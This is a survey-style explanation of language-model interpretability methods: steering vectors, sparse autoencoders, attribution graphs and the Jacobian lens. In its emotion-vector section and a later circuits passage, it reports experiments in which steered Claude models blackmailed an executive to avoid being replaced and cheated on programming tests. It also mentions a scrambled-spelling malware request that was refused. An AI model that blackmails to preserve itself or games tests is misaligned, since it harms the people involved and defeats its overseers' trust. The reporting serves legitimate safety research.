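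The same method works for requests that a model refuses and similar ones that it answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that changing activations along the resulting "refusal vector" can strongly affect how often a model refuses. The experimenter does not need to know why the average activations for the two sets of requests differ or how later layers use the difference.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

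To make a steering vector, someone has to think of a behaviour and collect texts for it. Researchers also want to find a model's features without guessing them in advance. Looking at single units doesn't work, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things.

A likely reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Two units, for example, can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

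(1, 0), (−½, 0.87), (−½, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. If only the first feature is present, the reading is 1 for the first and −½ for the other two, and a function that turns negative values into zero removes the false readings. If the first two features are present together, the reading for each is only ½. Superposition therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, as is the case for most topics in a large body of text.

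A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover the separate features. It is a small additional network, which researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. It turns an activation x into a much longer list of feature values z, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = N(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here N sets small and negative values to zero, and each column of D is one feature's direction. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

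|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of features with non-zero values)

The first term of an autoencoder's training objective rewards rebuilding the input accurately, and the second rewards using few features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten were active at a time. The paper cautions that such a list of features may be incomplete.

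To name a feature, researchers usually look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so. To steer with it, they hold its value at some chosen level s, which changes the activation to

x + (s − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the feature's current value and d_f its direction. This is again the addition of a vector, but its size depends on how active the feature already is.

The best-known demonstration came in May 2024, when Anthropic published a large set of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. For about a day, the public could talk to a version that brought the bridge into almost every conversation. The feature clearly influenced the output, but steering with it also made the model less useful, because it answered even questions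 about cooking with remarks about the bridge.

### Comparing steering with prompting

The obvious alternative is to ask the model to write about the bridge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with such prompts and with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. They used two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family and 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

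3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text, which they scored by AUROC (0.5 means guessing).

| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5–1) | Steering towards it (0–2) |
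|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature with a matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects best | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Direction of a probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin. The table also shows that tracking a concept well doesn't guarantee steering it well, since the probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

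One possible reason is that a probe can use units that the concept doesn't affect. Suppose the first of two units carries a concept plus some noise, while the second carries only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first unit, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). Steering with the probe's direction therefore changes the second unit too. The difference between averages avoids this error if the noise averages out.

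Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the comparison was unfair to autoencoders because many of the features had poor labels. Wu and colleagues had also suspected that the labels were a problem, since they often described single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people put on their posts in online forums, so a feature active on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. With these labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the original comparison, but still less well than prompts. They add that prompting is hard to beat because models learn to follow prompts during training, and they call feature steering a kind of "controlled damage".

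### Side effects and unreliable vectors

In Wu and colleagues' tests, stronger steering made every method's answers less relevant to the instruction. At some layers, as the strength increased, the target concept became more present in the answers and then less.

The effect of a steering vector also varies widely between inputs. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, cites earlier work in which vectors that were effective on average did nothing for some inputs and had the opposite effect on others, and some behaviours could not be steered at all. To find out why, Braun made steering vectors for 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. A vector worked more reliably if the differences in activations within each pair of training examples pointed in similar directions across pairs, and if the two groups of activations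 were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Newer methods are considerably better. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the fact that a prompt also changes a model's activations. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and subtracted the activations. The instruction had a large effect at some words and almost none at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every word. Their method therefore adjusts the push to the current activation:

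x + α N(w·x + b) v

They trained w, b and v at every layer to reproduce the changes that successful prompts had caused. On AxBench, the method scored 0.87 with the smaller Gemma model, where prompting scored 0.73, and 1.12 with the larger one, where prompting scored 1.08. The smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. Prompting remained better for many instructions about format. It was much better on one of the four models tested, which followed 86% of such instructions when prompted and 72% with the best steering method. Combining steering with prompts raised the share to 93%.

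*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) reports the opposite pattern of results. Its method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tried, but did worse than prompting on AxBench. No method is best at everything, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that most evaluations cover only a few behaviours. It treats systematic and predictable control as an open problem.

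### Vectors for emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied the basic recipe to a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who feel that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

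The resulting vectors track more than emotional words. When a user mentions having taken a painkiller, raising only the stated dose from safe to dangerous changes how active the vectors are. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

They then compared tracking with steering directly, and in this experiment the two agreed. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities tended to score high if they activated the "blissful" vector (r = 0.71) and low if they activated the "hostile" one (r = −0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the correlation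 between a vector's activity and the original scores predicted the effect of steering with that vector well (r = 0.85).

Other experiments concerned harmful behaviour. In one fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns from a company's emails that a new system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, while subtracting the same amount, or adding "calm", reduced it to zero. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated on the tests about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector strongly suppressed and about 70% of the time with it strongly increased. In one example, the steered model cheated but its text showed no sign of desperation.

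The vectors' names only partly predict their effects. Adding the "angry" vector at low strength made blackmail more common, but at high strength it made blackmail less common, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding "loving" made the model agree too readily with users' delusions, and subtracting it made the model harsh.

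These experiments show that the vectors influence behaviour, but not how the "desperate" vector leads to a threatening email. The commentary *how emotions affect llms*, from Stanford's Luo Lab, compares the approach to psychiatric monitoring and intervention, and says that the principles by which the model's parts work together are unclear. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* describes a search for the components that produce emotion signals, using input texts without emotion words so that differences in activity would come from the model's own processing and not from the wording.

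### Finding a fact and changing it

Tracking and steering do not always agree. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing* to find where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They added noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activation in one place at a time. If restoring it at a certain layer brought "Paris" back, they took that layer to be important for recalling the fact. They also changed weights in layers found this way so that the model would name a different city, and the success of these edits seemed to confirm that they had found where the fact was stored.

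Peter Hase and colleagues questioned this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). A successful edit at one layer does not show that the layer is necessary or better than others, so they edited facts at many layers and compared each edit's success with the tracing result. For overwriting a fact, the tracing results were essentially no help in choosing the best layer to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had found little effect.

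Causal tracing is an intervention, so the result doesn't mean that tracing found only a correlation. Tracing restores an activation, whereas editing overwrites a fact. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so an edit in one layer can override information that came from another.

### Two features for green

Features can also look alike but have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a Claude model that answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two of the features active then respond to similar texts about green, and both have direct effects on the output that make "green" and related words more likely. Suppressing one of them changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

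The two features differ in which later features they connect to. The one that matters leads to features involved in naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other leads to features for hex codes, the strings that specify colours on web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green, and found that suppressing the hex feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

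To see whether connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar features, in each of which only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one, and scored the ranking by

(rank of the effective feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

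| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the output words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Features are usually named from the texts that activate them, but those texts predicted a feature's effect only slightly better than chance. Information about its connections helped, but even with all the information, the effective feature in a group of four would rank about second on average. The test is small, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary.

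They applied the same idea to several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a similar blackmail scenario. One feature's connections suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Only the first made the model resort to blackmail when they increased it. A safety team relying on the labels could have monitored the others instead.

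### Does successful steering show understanding?

There is a reasonable case that successfully steering a model shows some understanding of it. Someone who labels a direction "desperate" and correctly predicts that adding it will make a model act more recklessly has learned something about the model. A merely correlated signal would not have passed this test. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore regard successful steering as good evidence that a feature's label is correct. Neuroscientists gave similar weight to the finding that an electrical current in area MT shifts a monkey's judgement of motion.

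The usual reply is that steering identifies only a place where intervening has an effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes this view, and warns that an intervention may affect several features at once or produce the behaviour by an unintended route. Prompting supports the reply. Anyone can steer a language model by typing an instruction, often more effectively than researchers with access to its activations can, and nobody would say this shows that the typist understands the network. Heyman and Vandeputte's improved method gets much of its effectiveness from imitating prompts. How well someone can steer a model is therefore a poor measure of how well they understand it.

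Braun found that vectors made from seven kinds of prompt pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. When several directions work, the success of one doesn't establish that the model itself uses it.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this more directly. They gave language models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations. In a second version, they shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They built a steering vector from activity on the correct prompts and added it to the model's activations on the shuffled ones. If the vector works by recreating the model's natural state, it should work when its size matches the difference between the two prompts' activations. Copying the activation itself from the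 correct prompt to the shuffled one should also work.

The table shows each intervention's effect as a fraction of the effect of copying the natural activations at that layer and all later layers.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the natural activation | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector at the natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |

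At its usual size, the vector was 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Equally large pushes in other directions did little in Llama, but in Qwen three other directions, including one built for a different task, worked at least as well as the steering vector. These vectors fail the requirement of Craver and colleagues that induced activity match natural activity in kind and range. The model's response to the push doesn't show what normally makes it translate. The study covers only one task and one layer in each model, and it changes only the activation at the last word of the prompt, while the natural state may be spread over several places.

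Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that supports a stronger conclusion. They trained a model on a puzzle in which each move changes the current state, and had it write down the state after every move. One part of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers altered the activation that represented this part but left the written text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases for one version of the puzzle and 91% for another. Random edits of the same kind led to this result in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had merely pushed the model towards some answer.

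This is better evidence of understanding than a changed answer, because to predict the result, the researchers had to know what the activation stood for and how the model would use it. An ordinary steering vector also worked on the first version of the puzzle, producing the intended next state in 64% of cases. The two interventions would have looked much the same from the answers alone, but at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the directions the researchers had identified as holding the state.

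Even the successful edit does not explain the computation. In the first version of the puzzle, blocking a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the second, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route through four connections accounted for 69%. The same kind of stored state can therefore feed into a simple route or a more distributed one, and researchers had to trace the connections to find out which.

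## Tracing single answers through a language model

A steering experiment can show that changing an activation changes the answer, but it doesn't show the steps in between. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to reconstruct those steps for one answer at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents them in a diagram called an *attribution graph*. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

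### How to build an attribution graph

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The answer alone doesn't show which of these happened.

The researchers begin by replacing the model's MLPs, whose neurons often respond to several unrelated things, with a more readable substitute. A sparse autoencoder would not do, because it only rebuilds the activation it reads. They use a *transcoder*, which reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. In their *cross-layer* version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

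predicted output of MLP ℓ = Σₖ Dₖℓ aₖ (for all layers k up to ℓ)

Here aₖ lists the feature values at layer k, and Dₖℓ contains the directions those features add at layer ℓ. Researchers train the transcoder much as they train a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token (a word or part of a word).

The predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from every other position, at the values they had in the real model. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the substitute works the same way as the model.

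The next step is to calculate how the active features feed each other. With attention frozen, their contributions simply add up. The total input to a feature t is

hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the value of an earlier feature s and wₛₜ is the weight from s to t. The sum also includes contributions from the words of the prompt and from the error terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has a value of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 3. If another feature contributes −0.5, the total is 2.5, and the "Texas" feature becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph.

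Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping the parts that most influence the answer. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand, such as those about Texas.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses both reasoning and a shortcut.

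The steps so far describe only the substitute, so the last step is to intervene on the real model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". As with the edits to Othello-GPT's board, the researchers could predict the new answer.

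### Two paths to 36 + 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a less familiar method. One path through the graph estimates the total, and another computes its last digit.

| Stage | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is about 36, the other about 59 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Looking up the combination | About 36 plus about 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
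| Describing the total | About 92 | Ends in 5 |

The two paths together give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

The middle stage is necessary because of how a feature adds up its inputs. If a feature receives a separate contribution from each number, its total input for a + b is

h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant

It follows that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the total is 5" should be active for both sums on the left and for neither on the right. But if both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. So the model can't go straight from the two numbers to a general feature for their total. It can instead have features for specific combinations of last digits, such as 6 and 9, and several of these can feed a feature for totals ending in 5.

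Ameisen and colleagues could also check what each arithmetic feature responds to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They corrected several of their own labels this way. For example, after looking at ordinary texts, they had thought the feature for "6 plus 9" responded to any total ending in 5. They point out that such mistakes must be much harder to notice with other features, such as those for different kinds of refusal.

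The researchers tested the two paths by reversing the sign of selected features, which is a stronger intervention than silencing them. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments are stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any exact account of how the digits combine.

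When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for its answer in this conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, with no sign of this method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, and learned to add by a separate process. A model that adds using the features in the graph does not need to carry a 1, which may be why the search for a carry in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 had mixed results, although those models may add differently.

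### Heuristics or waves

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in language models doing arithmetic. They proposed that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each detect some pattern in the numbers and promote the answers that fit it. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku, but they add that the rules feed into one another, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics".

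Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how models represent numbers. They found strong periodic patterns in the embeddings, like those in the small networks that learned modular addition. They also found small sets of directions that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. When they kept only these directions, the models could still do much of the arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a form of the clock algorithm, with a separate calculation for each remainder.

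The two descriptions overlap a lot. A feature for numbers ending in 6 repeats every ten numbers, so one can also describe it as a combination of waves. Ameisen and colleagues consider the features in Haiku essentially more and less precise versions of the method Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. But some important features respond to numbers that *begin* with certain digits, such as 95, and waves don't describe these well. Some less interpretable features in Haiku repeat only roughly, and may be artefacts of forcing a wave-like representation into separate features.

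The small networks showed that finding waves in a model isn't enough to establish that it uses the clock algorithm. Interventions on the separate paths in Haiku are better evidence about the steps, but neither of the other two studies used Haiku.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

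One reason for the failures is that the substitute is only a rough copy of the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for an 18-layer model, leaving out the error terms and using words that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The best substitute gave the same most likely next token as the model in 50% of cases. Its average error in reconstructing the MLP outputs was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the largest substitute for Haiku.

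In a graph, this missing part appears as error terms, which influence other features but are themselves unexplained. In one case, a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

The substitute may also compute the right activations through different steps than the real model. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a chain of seven steps in which "Copenhagen" features activate further "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version collapses this chain into features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but inaccurate if the real model has such a chain.

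To measure this problem, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to the substitute and the real model. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better at the less demanding task of ranking features by how much ablating another feature would affect them (rank correlation of 0.72).

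Some of the tests in the case studies are weaker than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the effects before that layer match the graph. They also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. They therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as from Austin to Sacramento, which their procedure does not guarantee.

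Freezing attention also prevents the original graph from explaining why the model takes information from one word and not another. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph shows only that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to fill this gap. An attention head compares the activation at the current position with the activation at each earlier one. If both activations are sums of features, the head's score is a sum over pairs of features:

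score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ (plus error and constant terms)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are feature values at the two positions, and mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. For "Aunt Sally", earlier heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Later heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from these heads' comparisons, the model predicted common names for aunts instead.

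The extension also explained how Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, which the original method had failed to do. Haiku has features that mark an option as correct, and certain attention heads attend to whichever option has those features. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by moving the features from one option to another.

Changing the "Sally" answer required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Freezing the other heads cut that number by more than half, which suggests that those heads normally compensate, much as other brain areas seem to do when part of a monkey's LIP is silent. Because the extended method uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, contributions through the MLPs no longer simply add up, and an explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied.

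### Deciding where to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, October 2025) traced how Haiku performs one skill, predicting line breaks, across many prompts. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed maximum width, and the models learn to predict where each line ends even though they can't see the page. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high confidence at every width.

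For example, if the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our". That line uses 34 characters and leaves 6. The next word, "fathers", needs 8 including the space, so the line has to end. The attribution graph shows the same calculation. Features for the length of each token feed features for the current position and the line width. These combine into features for the number of characters remaining, which combine with features for the planned next word to predict a line break.

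Ten features represent the position in the line, each active over its own range of character counts. The researchers suspected that these features were pieces of something simpler, so they averaged the model's activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and moving along it corresponds to counting characters. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in these averages.

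A simple probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, predicts the count very accurately (R² = 0.985) but misses the shape that the next step depends on. Its accuracy might wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The next step is to compare the count with the width, which lies on a similar curve. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other. If the curves were plain circles, with the count c at angle θc and the width w at angle θw, a head that rotates the first by θd would produce the score

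cos(θ(w − c − d))

This is highest when exactly d characters remain. Different heads use different offsets d, and together they give a precise estimate of the number of characters remaining. The model then represents this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum is enough to decide whether the word fits.

To test this account, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the dimensions that hold the count. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions. In a line with 42 characters, they replaced the average activation for 42 with that for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. They also found sequences of characters that interfere with the count by disrupting the attention heads, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

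This account is much fuller than the one for the capital of Texas. It describes the variables, how the model represents them and how attention compares them, and it covers many texts and widths. Besides using the graphs, the researchers had to notice the curve and analyse it by hand, which they expect to be difficult for concepts less orderly than numbers. The graphs were still useful. An earlier attempt with only probes and swaps had made little progress because the researchers were looking for the wrong variables.

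Other models may not be as good at predicting line breaks. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, compared several families of models with public weights and found that size alone does not determine how well a model does this.

### Training a network to be easier to trace

Researchers can also try to train a model that is readable from the start, instead of building a readable substitute for a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed every part the model could do without and studied what was left.

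One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. Someone can follow this circuit from input to output without a transcoder or error terms.

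The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well. At a given size, however, models with fewer connections are less capable. Larger models improved the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show how an ordinary model does the same task, though the researchers report early attempts to link the two.

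### Reading intermediate steps with the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a quicker way to find some of the intermediate steps in an ordinary model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the *Jacobian lens*, which translates an activation into words that it makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. To make the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a tiny change in that layer's activation h_ℓ would affect the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They then average over a thousand prompts:

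J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because an activation might lead to a particular word in one prompt for reasons mostly unrelated to what it usually represents.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

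The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that changing them affects the output. The spider result is more informative because the swap led to a different word, "6", which depends on a further step. The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the "8" direction, but swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer.

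The lens can also show several steps in order. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49. As the calculation moves through the layers, 21 reaches the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then 49. Separate interventions confirmed that each value matters at about the depth where the lens shows it.

The researchers call the part of the activations that the lens can read the *J-space*. It consists of combinations of a few lens directions, typically up to 25, and accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations, but it has a disproportionate effect on multi-step reasoning. To show this, they built probes for the unspoken concept in 90 two-step questions without using the lens, and split each probe's direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part produced the predicted answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the outside part.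 The outside part's rate fell to 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

Much of a model's computation takes place outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with a fixed line width, it breaks the lines in about the right places, but no character counts appear in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't change the breaks. But if someone asks how long the line is, the counts do appear, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use the same information with or without the J-space, depending on the task, and a researcher who relied on the lens alone would miss the entire mechanism for breaking lines.

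The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. It shows intermediate results but not how the model produces them. For the spider question, it shows the step between the web and the number of legs, but not the features and attention heads that connect the steps. An attribution graph is meant to show these, so the two methods complement each other.

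### From one answer to others

The graph for 36 + 59 is a partial mechanistic account of how the model reaches its answer. It identifies parts, gives each a role and shows how they combine, so someone who understands it can predict roughly what changing a part will do. It doesn't explain the attention patterns it takes as given or the contents of its error terms, and it did not predict the answer 91. It does not meet Petrucco's standard, which is to explain an outcome as clearly as we can explain how a key starts an engine.

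The feature for adding 6 and 9 provides the best evidence that parts of the account apply more widely. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in many texts that aren't obviously about arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict that a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it contributes to the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Lindsey and colleagues can't yet explain what leads the model to add in these texts, or how it selects the numbers.

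Other mechanisms are less consistent. When Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the line began, and suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". This shows that the model planned the rhyme in that poem. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder has no features for some of the planned words.

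It is also hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism, because different features can do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have even more specialised features. Grouping features by hand works around this problem for a single prompt, but comparisons between prompts then depend on the researcher's judgement.

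Researchers could in principle read the weights between features directly instead of tracing one prompt at a time, which would give a kind of connectome for the substitute model. But many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they don't affect what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues got clear results for addition by restricting the map to features that are active on two-digit sums. Even in the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features.

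## Can a large trained network be described compactly at all?

Even a map of only the features that one 18-layer model uses for two-digit sums has 2,931 entries. Better tools may reduce such maps to something a person can grasp, or no simpler description may exist. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues for the second possibility. Timothy Lillicrap helped develop the Go program AlphaGo, and Konrad Kording had earlier tested neuroscience's methods on the video-game chip.

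### The case against a short description

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what those lines do. Training then sets millions of weights. Researchers can inspect all of them, but nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

Lillicrap and Kording's first premise is that understanding requires a compact description. They offer this as an observation about people so far, and allow that other minds might understand without one. They value compact descriptions because people can use them, for example to invent variants. They also set a demanding test, which is that a description of a trained network should let someone write the code for an equally good network without training it.

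Lillicrap and Kording draw their second premise from games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, with little success. Any short list of rules leaves out much that would improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games, even counting only the reasonably probable ones, and they expect a network that plays well to reflect this complexity.

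The third premise is that broad competence includes knowing facts that can't be derived from general principles. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know megabytes of information about each. A network as capable as a person would need similar knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording add that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that the compressed networks were still not understandable.

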